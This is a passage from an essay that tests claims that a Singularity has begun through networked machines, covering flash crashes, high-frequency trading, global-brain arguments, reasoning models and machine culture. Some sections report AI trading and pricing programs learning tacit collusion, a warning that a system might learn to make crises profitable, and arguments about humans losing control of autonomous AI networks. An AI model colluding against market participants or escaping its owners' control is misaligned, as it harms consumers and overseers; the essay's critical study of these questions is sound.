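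This pattern on a chart could equally come from dozens of programs rushing to sell or from one seller whose order filled dozens of separate offers to buy at lower and lower prices. Johnson's definition covers both cases because it requires ten movements in the same direction, regardless of how many decisions caused them.

The four months in Golub's study were among the worst of the period and may not be typical. The sweep marks show how a crash travelled through the order book but not who sent the order. Golub and colleagues suspected high-frequency traders, because the events were so fast and ordinary investors cannot send sweep orders. They also found that in 38% of the crashes, programs cancelled the best offers on display before anyone could trade with them, and faster than the public data feed could report. So regulation can explain why an order fell through the book, and cancellations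 by other machines help explain why so few offers were there to stop it. Over the minute after a crash, the average gap between the best prices for buyers and sellers more than doubled, from 0.24% to 0.58% of the share price.

*Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017) tested the two explanations on 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008. Many programs trading together should move the best price in many small steps, while one large order should move it in a single jump. In nearly 60% of the events, one order moved the price by at least half a percent, and in more than 40%, that order alone met the 0.8% threshold. A person could have sent such an order. However, the data recorded times only to the nearest second, a serious weakness for events that last a fraction of a second.

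Braun and colleagues also offer a reason why some shares crash more than others. Goldman Sachs had 124 events in 2008 and Apple had nine. Goldman's order book had many empty price levels, so a large sell order pushed the price down further before it met a buyer. Johnson and colleagues had noticed that the ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions, and suggested a link between these events and the banking crisis. Thin order books during the crisis would produce the same link without any new phase of machine trading.

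In the most recent study, Henrichs and his colleagues used better clocks and counted 526 events in 100 heavily traded shares in 2014, and 1,461 in a similar group in 2021. Most came just after the market opened or closed, when traders cancel many orders and the book is thin. The largest price jumps tended to happen on little trading, which also suggests gaps in the book. They concluded that it hardly matters whether people or programs do the trading, since both can cancel orders. They could not see the full order book, so their explanation is a well-supported guess about many of the events and does not rule out crowding in the rest.

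These counts allow a rough test of whether the problem is growing out of control. There were about 6 events per share per year in 2007 and 2008, and about 5 in 2014. The figure for 2021 is nearly 15, but almost a third of that year's events happened in American Airlines on 28 January, during a short squeeze, when people who had bet against certain shares rushed to buy them back as crowds of small investors pushed the prices up. Without that day the figure is below 10. The comparison is loose because the samples differ. There may well have been a real increase, but a modest one for a period in which machines took over nearly all trading.

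Premise 1 holds up well for events shorter than a second, because nobody can intervene in a price fall that lasts 400 milliseconds. The evidence that machines create these events by reacting to one another is much weaker. Many of the events look like the effect of a large order in a thin market, which would also have moved the price in 1950, though more slowly.

### A race with a finishing line

Trading speed might still be a runaway process even if the crashes are not. A trader who wants to snipe a stale quote only needs to be faster than the others. If one firm buys better equipment, its rivals have to match it, and then the first firm needs something better still, so they never reach a speed at which they can stop upgrading.

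The sociologist Donald MacKenzie followed this race through more than 300 interviews with traders, engineers and others for *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2021). In 2010 Spread Networks opened a cable from Chicago to New Jersey at a cost of about $300 million. It was straighter than the existing routes, which cut the round trip from about 16 thousandths of a second to 13. Signals travel through glass at only two thirds of their speed in air, so within a few years firms had made the cable out of date by building chains of microwave towers, which cut the round trip to a little over 8 thousandths.

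There is not much left to gain on that route. The data centres are about 1,180 kilometres apart. Light in a vacuum would take 7.9 thousandths of a second to make the round trip, and no message can travel faster. Firms have since turned to smaller gains, such as specialized chips and shorter cables inside the data centre, where each metre of cable adds about five billionths of a second. The curve of trading speed therefore looks like Terry Bisson's S-curve for transport, with a known upper limit set by the speed of light.

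A second limit is how much traders can gain by being faster. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured this in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), using 43 days of messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Ordinary market data record only completed trades, but the messages also include orders and cancellations that arrived too late, so the researchers could see who lost each race. A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They accounted for about a fifth of all trading volume, and six firms made up more than 80% of the winners and losers.

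The average race was worth only about half the smallest amount by which a price can change. The researchers estimated that such races were worth a total of about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. That money comes from other investors, who pay slightly more to trade because whoever quotes them a price has to allow for the risk of being sniped. In *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (2020), Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov supported this explanation by showing that trading became cheaper when rain or snow disrupted the microwave links between Chicago and New York.

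The race for speed therefore keeps itself going without leading to anything in particular. Firms may spend almost the whole $5 billion at stake trying to win it, but they have no reason to spend much more than that for long. A faster link moves money from slower traders to faster ones, but it doesn't help anyone invent the next link, whereas in Good's intelligence explosion a better designer helps invent the next designer.

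### Shiller's "financial singularity"

In *The Mirage of the Financial Singularity* (2015), the economist Robert Shiller considered a different end point, which he did not believe markets would reach. So many clever people and computers would be studying the markets that every asset would have the right price. Nobody could then beat the market by skill, and people might as well leave all investment decisions to a program.

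His book *Irrational Exuberance* (2000) gives the main reason. Prices depend partly on the stories people tell one another about the future, and those stories change in ways that past data do not reveal. During the short squeeze of January 2021, for example, programs did nearly all the trading in American Airlines on the 28th, but the excitement behind it came from people.

In 1980, Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz gave a logical reason why market prices can't all stay right. Research costs money, and traders pay for it because they hope to find a wrong price. If every price were already right, nobody would pay for research, and prices would soon stop being right. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of research, which brings prices closer to being right, but some errors remain.

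Shiller's argument is convincing, but it doesn't address most of the claim that a Singularity already exists. In his financial singularity, markets would be calm and prices would hardly ever surprise anyone. People who think that markets have escaped human control mean something much less orderly, and they could agree with him that prices are often wrong.

### Programs that learn

The programs in most of these studies followed fixed rules. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market whose traders learned by trial and error. The programs could not communicate and had no instruction to cooperate, but they often settled into trading less aggressively than they would have if they were competing, which raised profits for all of them. Prices also became less informative. The simulation let the programs practise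 against one another for far longer than conditions in a real market stay the same.

The Bank of England considered the same risk in April 2025, warning that firms relying on similar AI models might take similar positions and all sell at once. It also said that a trading system could learn that crises are profitable and act in ways that make them more likely. The Bank did not report a case of either.

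Large language models have so far been less impressive as traders. In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six of them $10,000 each to trade digital-currency contracts. After about two weeks, two had made a profit and four had lost heavily, with OpenAI's GPT-5 down by more than half. Two weeks is too short to measure skill, and AI has improved a great deal since. But these models take seconds or longer to reason about a decision, so they cannot compete in a race that lasts ten millionths of a second.

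A learning system can spend all night working out a simple rule, which a fast chip then applies the next morning. Johnson's fast programs were crude because they had no time for complex calculations while trading, but their rules could still have taken a lot of computation to find beforehand. If many firms use the same few AI models to find their rules, they may well arrive at similar ones. The market would then have fewer strategies for the same number of traders, which is the condition that produces crashes in Johnson's model.

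## Whether the network acts as a single agent

A market in which many firms trade by similar rules could crash without anyone intending it. That would be enough for premise 2, that interactions between machines produce behaviour nobody designed. But people who look for the Singularity in networks often go further and describe the market or the Internet as something that thinks, has aims or is waking up. If they are right, a network could meet even Vinge's condition of a superhuman intelligence.

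### Behaviour that nobody designed

People usually call such behaviour "emergent", a word with two meanings. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) calls the behaviour of a whole weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the rules that the parts obey, and strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from facts about the parts, even in principle.

One of his examples of weak emergence is the Game of Life. A player fills in some squares of a grid and then repeatedly applies the same rules. A filled square stays filled if two or three of its eight neighbours are filled, an empty square fills if exactly three are, and every other square ends up empty. The rules include nothing about movement, yet one pattern of five squares, the glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps, so it seems to crawl across the grid.

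The price of the fly book was weakly emergent too. Neither bookseller planned it, but it followed from the two programs' rules, and once Eisen had worked those out it was hardly surprising. Chalmers thinks emergence is partly psychological, because it depends on what an observer finds interesting and hard to work out. He therefore accepts that a process can stop being emergent when somebody understands it, even though its effects stay the same.

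Premise 2 is true in this weak sense. The flash crash of 2010 is a good example. The mini flash crashes are a poorer one, because a single large order can explain many of them.

Nobody has shown that markets are strongly emergent. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case, and that someone who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about conscious experience could deduce everything else, including economics. Markets can be hard to predict even if their behavior is deducible in principle. Mathematicians have proved that no single method can predict, for every starting pattern in the Game of Life, whether it will eventually die out. American regulators had detailed trading records of the flash crash and still needed nearly five months to explain it.

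A system is harder to predict when its parts change their own rules. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) defines a complex adaptive system as one whose parts learn from experience and whose overall behaviour depends on many local interactions, though it may have hubs. Such a system also responds to outside events and its own internal state, organizes itself, and has weakly emergent behaviour. The stock market is an example, since traders drop strategies that lose money. The booksellers' programs never changed their multipliers, so they don't qualify.

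A group can also find an answer before any of its members knows it. In *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (1991), the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins describes a large ship that lost its gyrocompass, the instrument that shows true north, while entering a harbour. The sailors could still sight landmarks, but only as angles from the ship's bow. To draw a sighting on the chart, they now had to add the magnetic compass heading and two corrections to it. Fixing a position takes three sightings, so this meant nine additions. Because the extra numbers are the same for every sighting, adding them together once and then adding the total to each sighting takes only five.

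After a rather chaotic search, the ship's team settled into a stable way of sharing the new work. Nobody had planned it in advance, though a designer might have chosen a similar arrangement. Some of what the sailors did was deliberate, but Hutchins found that the division of labour arose as each of them adapted to the task immediately in front of them. He concludes that the organization discovered the solution before the people in it learned it.

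This is a convincing case of a group solving a problem, but the conditions were very favourable. The sailors all wanted to avoid running aground, could talk to one another, and would soon have noticed if their positions were wrong. Traders and AI agents on the Internet usually have none of these advantages.

### Four different claims

Someone who calls a network an agent may be claiming any of the following:

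- its behaviour as a whole is unplanned;
- it processes information;
- it pursues goals;
- it is conscious.

None of these implies the next. A traffic jam can drift backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. Nobody planned that, but the jam does not process information, whereas a market does, as in Hayek's example of tin.

To count as intelligent, a group should arguably do better than its best member would alone. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to the more than two million AI agents on Moltbook, and they failed. The share market would also have failed on 6 May 2010, when some shares in sound companies sold for a penny each, because hardly any trader working alone would have sold at that price.

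A simple test of whether a system has a goal is to block its usual route and see whether it finds another. A hiker heading for the valley will climb out of a hollow that would stop a rolling ball. Markets seem to pass this test, because when tin runs short, manufacturers find substitutes and keep producing. But the manufacturers' own goals could explain this, so it is not clear that the market has a separate one. A better sign would be an aim that persisted even when it conflicted with what nearly all buyers and sellers wanted. Land thinks growth for its own sake is such an aim, though he also says the process has no set point to steer towards.

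Consciousness is a separate matter. A system is conscious if there is something it feels like to be that system. A chess program pursues a goal effectively, but few people think it feels anything when it loses.

Premise 2 requires only unplanned behaviour, while Vinge's condition requires superhuman information processing. Premise 5, that nobody can steer or stop the process, does not strictly require any of the four, but it would be more plausible if the network pursued goals, because the network might then find ways around attempts to stop it.

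### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

The global brain is the idea that people, computers and networks together form one planet-wide thinking system. Schneider has set it out unusually carefully, in four premises.

She begins with the premise that "hyperintelligent" AI will exist. The term covers both superintelligence, which outdoes people in every way, and what she calls savant systems, general intelligences that are far better than people at some things and worse at others. When she wrote, chatbots could already draw on much of the Internet within seconds, but they also made up facts and told users what they wanted to hear. She therefore considers the premise already true. The premise is easy to satisfy, and AI has improved a great deal since she finished the paper in January 2025.

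Her second premise is that at least one such system is a global brain. It would be a complex adaptive system with an integrated presence across the whole Internet, and would include leading apps and search engines or cooperate with them. She gives Alphabet as an example of how one might develop. Its search engine, email, maps and translation service share data and AI models, and the company has good commercial reasons to connect them more closely.

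The nodes premise concerns people. A camera that films a beach is a one-way node because it only sends information. A "d-node", or dynamical node, sends information and also responds to what comes back. Schneider thinks people could become d-nodes through brain implants, but that many already are through social media. If a user lingers over an angry video, the program shows more like it, and these affect what the user believes and watches next.

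The last premise is that if the other three are true, people who are "wired in" in this way are part of a global brain, and the conclusion follows directly.

Schneider judges that the first and third premises hold. She finds the second difficult to establish, but expects it to become true within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, if current trends continue. It is difficult partly because nobody can say exactly where such a network begins and ends, since a single app may serve several networks at once. Governments may also secretly run what she calls shadow megasystems, which combine public data with their own, and a global brain that might be hidden is hard to disprove. But Schneider admits that she does not know whether one exists, and her forecast gives a range of dates, so it can at least be shown to be premature.

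The last premise deserves more doubt than Schneider gives it. A dog and its owner respond to each other all day without becoming parts of one animal. Likewise, a d-node with a phone can interact with a global brain without being part of it in any strong sense. Schneider can reply that her definition of a global brain includes human users, but then her conclusion depends on how she defines the term. She doubts that using a laptop makes it part of the user's mind, though she thinks a well-integrated implant might be.

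### Leashed or autonomous

Schneider also distinguishes a "leashed in" global brain, which an organization controls, from an autonomous one. The autonomous kind makes decisions, sets goals and acts on them, perhaps in ways its owners can neither predict nor understand. She does not require it to have beliefs, desires or free will. The two kinds can overlap, since a company might control most of a system but not all of it.

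A global brain under human control would be alarming if a dictator ran it, but it would count against premise 5. The claim that the Singularity has begun requires a global brain that acts autonomously.

Schneider explains how people might lose control of AI systems. Each AI company tests and corrects its own models, but rival companies' models also interact with one another, and no company or government has authority over the combination. She compares studying one model to understand the combination to studying a single bird to explain a flock. She cites an OpenAI experiment in which teams of programs played hide-and-seek in a simulated world and learned to stockpile objects to gain an advantage.

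OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is a good example of unplanned behaviour but a weak example of new goals. The researchers gave the programs the goal of hiding or seeking, and the programs found unexpected ways to achieve it. An autonomous global brain would need goals that none of its owners had given to any of its parts.

### An economy by the same standard

Schneider names an economy as an example of a complex adaptive system, so her definition of a global brain may also cover an ordinary economy. An economy has nodes, such as people, warehouses and data centres, and it draws on Internet content because businesses constantly read it. The economy of 1985 did not draw on Internet content, but gaining access to that content cannot by itself have turned the economy into a brain.

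A global brain must also have many of the abilities of a human brain, such as memory, prediction and face recognition. An economy predicts in a sense, because the price of wheat for delivery next summer reflects what traders expect of the harvest. It also keeps records of old debts, which is a kind of memory. But only particular people and cameras in the economy can recognize faces. Neither an economy nor the Internet has nearly as many abilities as a brain unless we count the abilities of its parts, and by that standard every village has them all.

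Finally, Schneider's definition requires a global brain either to be under an organization's control or to have goals and act on them. Nobody controls a market economy, so it would qualify only if it had goals of its own and acted on them. Schneider also specifies that a global brain is an artificial, hyperintelligent system, which excludes the economy of 1985 but may not exclude an economy full of clever machines. Her definition therefore does not settle whether a global brain would be a new kind of agent or just an economy with much better equipment.

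One possible sign of a new agent is what Schneider, following work in complexity science, calls dissolvence. When cells form a body, they lose freedoms they would have had alone, and the body gains efficiency. She notes that people already find it hard to avoid Google if their colleagues use it. But a cell taken out of the body usually dies, while a Gmail user can switch providers in an afternoon. A monopoly would also restrict people's choices, even if it were not a brain.

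### Older and newer global brains

The idea is older than the Internet. In *World Brain* (1938), H. G. Wells imagined a constantly updated encyclopedia, with copies all over the world, as a "new all-human cerebrum".

In the 1990s the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen proposed a mechanism for the idea. Links between web pages should grow stronger when readers follow them, just as connections between brain cells grow stronger when the cells are often active together. He and Johan Bollen tried this on a web of 150 common English nouns, and the links, which were random at first, came to connect related words. Schneider considers this older school of thought utopian. Its supporters expected the Internet to join its users into something like a self-aware nervous system for the planet, and did not foresee social media bubbles or the difficulty of controlling AI.

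Heylighen was right about the mechanism. Recommendation programs now learn from what billions of people click on, and they process information on a scale that did not exist in 1997, but there is no good evidence that this has led to self-awareness.

Robert Wright's *The God Test* (2026) draws on the French priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who thought that human minds were forming a "noosphere", or sphere of thought, around the Earth. Teilhard's planetary brain had human brains as its neurons, and Wright adds AI models. Each model is a brain of brains because it has absorbed a condensed version of what a great many people know, so a network of such models and people would be a "brain of brains of brains". Wright presents this as a future we have to think about seriously, and says only that the network would increasingly "resemble" a global brain.

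Wright argues that evolution could have a purpose even if it works entirely by natural selection, and that an AI-rich noosphere would then be a purposeful superorganism. In Undark's *Book Review*, the science writer Anil Ananthaswamy calls this possibly the most contentious part of the book. Even if Wright is correct about evolution, it would not follow that the superorganism has goals, because a purposeful process can produce things that have none, as a furniture factory does when it makes chairs.

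### An explosion of many minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think that the search for one great mind is a mistake and that intelligence has always been social. They attribute earlier "intelligence explosions" to new ways of thinking together rather than to better individual brains. Primates became cleverer as their groups grew larger. Language let people build on what others had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any member could.

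One of their examples is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy as a whole. The accounting system, they write, was "functionally more intelligent than he was". That is fair if it means that the system could keep track of a city's grain and the scribe could not. But the scribe could also bargain, raise children and notice a fire in the granary, so the example shows at most that the system was superior at one task.

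Evans and his co-authors expect the next intelligence explosion to involve billions of people and far more AI agents, which will copy themselves, divide up work and recombine the results. They compare its growth to that of a city. They also write that "in a very real sense, the intelligence explosion is already here". Their evidence includes the debates inside reasoning models and the people who now work alongside AI.

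If writing and bureaucracy were intelligence explosions, the term covers any large improvement in how minds work together. Good used it for machines designing better machines. It is much easier to show that an intelligence explosion in the broader sense has begun. The argument about writing and bureaucracy resembles Shalizi's argument about the industrial revolution. Shalizi has also written about large AI models with James Evans and others.

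Their picture also gives little support to premise 5. They want people to stay involved at every level and to build institutions in which AI systems check one another, as the branches of a government do. They would not propose this if they thought nobody could steer the process.

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) defend a narrower version of the idea, that varied teams of AI agents will make deeper discoveries than a single superintelligence. One of their examples is the stomach ulcer. An influential 1954 study seemed to show that bacteria were not to blame, and most researchers stopped looking for a bacterial cause. A few dissenters kept pursuing the hypothesis, and by 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren had good evidence that bacteria were the cause. A team of like-minded experts might have given up on the hypothesis for good.

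The benefit of working together comes from variety, which AI agents may lack because many of them run on the same few models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open whether a group of similar language models gains anything from working together. Even if a team of agents makes discoveries, it is working on a problem that somebody chose.

### Voices inside a reasoning model

Evans and his co-authors rely heavily on *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study that two of them helped to write. Kim, Lai and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models, which are trained to write out their working before they answer. They gave each model 8,262 problems in subjects such as mathematics, science and logic, and compared the working with that of similar models without this training.

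Kim and colleagues used another AI model to check DeepSeek-R1's working for signs of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint and disagreements. The working was about 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain questions and answers, even after they allowed for its greater length. In one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five "voices", including a sceptic that rechecked assumptions and a voice that recalled similar reactions. They call this a society of thought.

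They had tested the judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned words to the right person 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. That is fairly good, but those debates really did have several speakers. The judge's success at telling them apart does not show that a model's reasoning contains several speakers, since one person thinking aloud can also ask questions and change direction.

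The researchers then found a pattern of activity inside a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 that was associated with words like "Oh!", which people use in conversation to express surprise. They had the model play Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For instance, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised the model's accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

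This is good evidence that the pattern matters, but weaker evidence that conversation matters. Strengthening a random conversational pattern raised accuracy only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. Surprise may help mainly by making the model stop and check its arithmetic, which it did much more often.

In a further experiment, the team trained a small model on Countdown and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. It also began to ask itself questions and consider conflicting approaches without being rewarded for either, so the behaviour was weakly emergent. Models that first practised on written dialogues learned faster than those that practised on monologues about the same problems. In one pair, the dialogue-trained model reached 40% accuracy while the monologue-trained model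 levelled off at around 18%.

Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a model's reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. Evans and his co-authors are less cautious and describe a society debating "inside every reasoning model".

Either way, we can infer little from the study about the world as a whole. The voices in a model's working appear in one continuous text, so each can draw on everything the others have written, and training rewards them jointly for one correct answer. Companies and AI agents on the Internet keep secrets, profit from one another's mistakes and answer to different owners. Prices convey some of their private information, but nobody rewards the whole network for getting something right. *Networked AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists how local adaptation relates to the behaviour of the whole system as an open question.

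### From organization to mind

The world's people and machines may one day be organized as well as a brain is. Two thought experiments address whether they would then together have a mind.

In *The China Brain*, Block (1978) argues against functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. For example, pain is whatever state injuries cause and that leads to wincing, complaining and so on, regardless of what the system is made of. Block imagines giving each of a billion people in China a two-way radio and one simple rule, such as "if satellites display the letter G and a certain signal arrives, send this reply and change the letter to M". For an hour, the rules together control an artificial body exactly as your brain controls yours. If functionalism is true, the whole system feels pain when the body stubs its toe, which Block thinks is absurd.

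Block rejects the objection that a billion people with radios would be far too slow to form a mind, because speed should not matter. We might meet intelligent beings whose conversations we could follow only through time-lapse film, and we would not deny that they had minds. Likewise, trading in millionths of a second does not bring a market any closer to having a mind, though it may shut people out of that market.

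The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland objected instead to the numbers in Block's example. According to Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, they argued that a system complex enough to represent a mind in Block's way would need at least 10 to the power of 30 million people. That is about the number of on-off patterns that 100 million light-sensitive cells can form, and a human eye has roughly that many cells. Nobody has reliable intuitions about a crowd of that size. But Block's example at least shows that one can accept everything about how a system is organized and still reasonably doubt that it feels anything.

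Eric Schwitzgebel (2014) offers a counterargument in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*. Materialists believe that people are conscious because of how their matter is organized. Most accept that rabbits are conscious too, and would say the same of aliens that behaved like us. Schwitzgebel asks them to imagine friendly aliens that look like woolly mammoths but have, instead of neurons, ten million insects in their heads and humps. He argues that if these aliens can discuss Shakespeare, it would be prejudice to use the gaps between the insects as a reason to deny that the aliens are conscious.

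Schwitzgebel then argues that the United States has whatever materialists usually think is special about brains. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. The country has about 300 million people, each with some 100 million light-sensitive cells per eye. If only one three-hundredth of what stimulates those cells counts as information from other people, that also makes 100 trillion connections. Quantity alone is not enough, since a huge download is not conscious. But the country also responds to threats, guards its borders, counts its population in a census and announces its position on foreign affairs. He thinks it acts at least as intelligently as a small mammal.

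Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing it, the objection that the United States' abilities may come almost entirely from the intelligence of individual Americans, and hardly at all from the way they are connected. Schwitzgebel answered that much of a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may likewise come from one part of its brain, which then informs the rest. François Kammerer's *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015) proposed a principle that would let materialists avoid the conclusion that the country is probably conscious. Schwitzgebel's reply, *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, argued that the principle looked ad hoc and might not even rule out consciousness in existing groups of people.

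Schwitzgebel is not sure that he has shown the United States to be conscious. He may instead have shown that materialists need a better theory, or that nobody should trust grand theories of consciousness. Even if his argument is right, it supports consciousness in states more than in a global brain, because it relies on the United States acting as a unit. He remarks in passing that the United States, Germany and South Africa combined do not act as a unit to the same degree, and that humanity as a whole may not either.

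Humanity as a whole has no army or congress. It may have come closest to pursuing a goal in repairing the ozone layer, under a 1987 treaty that every country eventually joined. Scientists and diplomats chose that goal and wrote it down, so it did not emerge from a network without anyone intending it.

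## Whether machines have a culture of their own

A population can share a culture without being a single mind. French speakers, for example, share a language but think separately. So premise 3 of the six-premise argument, that behaviour passes from machine to machine and evolves, could be true even if no network ever thinks or has goals.

"Technoculture" had a milder meaning before anyone made this claim. Constance Penley and Andrew Ross used it in 1991 as the title of a book of essays about what people do with new technology. Ross wrote about computer hackers, and Penley about women who used photocopiers to circulate their own stories about the *Star Trek* characters Kirk and Spock. Premise 3 requires machines that pick up habits from other machines. Human culture shaped by technology plainly exists, but it doesn't support the premise, because people do all the learning and inventing.

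### Five conditions

Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine culture*, define culture as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from one another. Nothing in this definition requires the individuals to be human. Culture evolves, they add, through variation, transmission and selection. Premise 3 needs these three conditions and two more:

1. Transmission: machines get the behaviour from other machines.
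2. Variation: different machines behave differently.
3. Selection: some variants spread because they are more useful, say, or easier to copy.
4. Accumulation: later machines build on what earlier ones left, until they can do things that none could have worked out alone.
5. Independence: people do not direct the process.

The first condition alone rules out a lot. When a company updates the software on a million phones, they all change their behaviour, but the change comes from the company rather than from other phones.

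Transmission, variation and selection are enough for a modest culture. In parts of West Africa, young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts with stones by watching their elders, and neighbouring groups do it differently. But the technique shows little sign of having improved over the generations, whereas human stone tools eventually led to steel ones. A Singularity also needs accumulation, because a culture that changes without building on itself, as fashions in first names do, doesn't advance, and independence, because a culture that people direct is still under human control.

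### A third replicator

The psychologist Susan Blackmore has argued since the late 2000s that machines are starting a new kind of evolution. She begins with Richard Dawkins's idea of a replicator, anything that gets copied with variations when only some of the copies survive. Genes were the first. When our ancestors began to imitate one another, they created a second, which Dawkins named the meme: an idea, tune or habit that people copy. Memes spread if people tend to copy them, even if doing so does those people no good, as with chain letters. Blackmore thinks digital information becomes a third replicator once machines themselves copy, vary and select it. She first called such information "temes" and later "tremes". It would spread if machines tended to copy it, whether or not it was useful to people.

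In the New York Times in 2010, Blackmore conceded that people still did most of the varying and selecting, but she thought this was changing. It has since changed a great deal. Language models now generate billions of words of new text, and ranking programs determine which of it people see.

One objection is that a joke does not become a new kind of thing when somebody emails it. Blackmore can answer that the machinery matters because computers copy more accurately than brains and in far greater numbers. The anthropologist Dan Sperber has a deeper objection to the idea of replicators in culture generally. People who retell a story rebuild it from what they remember, and their changes tend to go in predictable directions, so little real copying takes place. A computer copies a file exactly, but a language model that reads a post and writes its own version is more like the person retelling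 the story. Blackmore could drop the requirement of exact copying and still argue that culture evolves. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) points out that cultural transmission tolerates large changes and need not reproduce any particular belief.

The most important objection to premise 3 is that machines usually select by standards people have set. A video site's ranking program promotes whatever keeps viewers watching, because the company earns money that way. That is still selection, and it can have results the company did not want. But dogs also evolved under selection by breeders, and this did not put them beyond human control.

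### Machine culture with people in it

Brinkmann and colleagues use "machine culture" for culture that machines either generate or pass on, so the term covers much that involves people. One of their examples is the program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that it estimated a human would play one time in 10,000. The move probably came from games AlphaGo had played against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with no human games and played 4.9 million against itself in three days.

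Professional players then learned from the machine. Their decisions had hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, but they improved sharply after AlphaGo's victory. Some of the improvement came from moves that neither people nor AlphaGo had played before.

AlphaGo Zero's training was not culture by Brinkmann and colleagues' own definition, because the program learned alone. Its discoveries became culture when people copied them. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and Rahwan (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, found that human groups can preserve a strategy discovered by a machine, provided people can learn it and see that it works. In both cases the machine supplies the variation, and people pass it on and do much of the selecting. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in language, where AI produces new usages and people and institutions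 choose among them.

Machines also transmit culture when chatbots teach, and select it when recommendation programs choose what people read. So they now take part in all three processes, but people remain involved in all these examples.

### What trading programs learn from one another

Machines in the stock market have responded to one another for decades, but that alone does not give them a culture. Donald MacKenzie, the sociologist who followed the race for speed between Chicago and New Jersey, also studied how trading algorithms interact. The University of Edinburgh's *A Material Sociology of High-Frequency Trading* describes the project, which ran from 2018 to 2022 and relied mainly on interviews. In one paper, MacKenzie borrowed the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of an "interaction order", the largely unwritten rules that people follow in one another's presence, such as queueing.

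Trading programs queue too, since on many exchanges the earliest of several orders at the same price trades first. A program that cancels an order loses its place. Programs can also mislead one another. In 2011 the trader Michael Coscia used a program that placed a small order he wanted filled and large orders on the other side of the market that he meant to cancel. Other traders' programs treated the large orders as a sign of real demand and adjusted their prices. In 2015 an American court convicted him of this practice, known as spoofing.

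The other programs reacted to Coscia's, but they did not learn to spoof from it. Coscia had hired a programmer to write it. Tricks like this mostly spread when people change jobs, read about them or spot them in trading data and write new code. Trading methods certainly vary, and firms drop the ones that lose money and build on the rest, but the methods pass through people on the way. (Interviews are a good way to find this out, but not to detect habits that programs have picked up without anyone noticing.)

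Some programs do learn from experience, like the simulated traders that came to compete less. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews similar results for pricing programs, which learned to keep prices high in simulations and seem to do so at real petrol stations and online shops. But each program adapts to its rival by its own trial and error and does not pass on what it learns, so a new program would have to start from nothing.

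### Agreeing on a letter

Language models can pick up habits from one another more directly, because they can read what other models write. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with a game. In each turn, the researchers paired two of 24 agents at random, and each agent chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five turns, and its instructions mentioned a single partner rather than a group.

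With each of the four models tested, the whole group ended up using one letter. Groups using three of the models did so by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, at a similar speed.

The group also had preferences that its members did not. Agents of one model with nothing in memory chose M over Q 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically different from chance, so testing one agent on its first move would not have revealed the preference. After failing with M and then with Q, an agent went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. By their third turn, agents were choosing M about 56% of the time, and the lead grew as they met M more often.

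The researchers then added agents that always played the other letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to overturn an established convention.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argued that a rule in the simulation's code favoured any letter that had already produced a match, which made agreement trivial. They also suspected that the models' training data included descriptions of similar games. When they showed the instructions to 14 models, most identified a coordination game and identified repeating the move as the best response to a match.

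The experimenters answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the rule was a standard part of the game. They added that knowing the best move for two players would not produce agreement among 24, because the group would split between several letters if every pair stuck to the first one that worked. A memorized ending also would not explain why a few stubborn agents could change the result.

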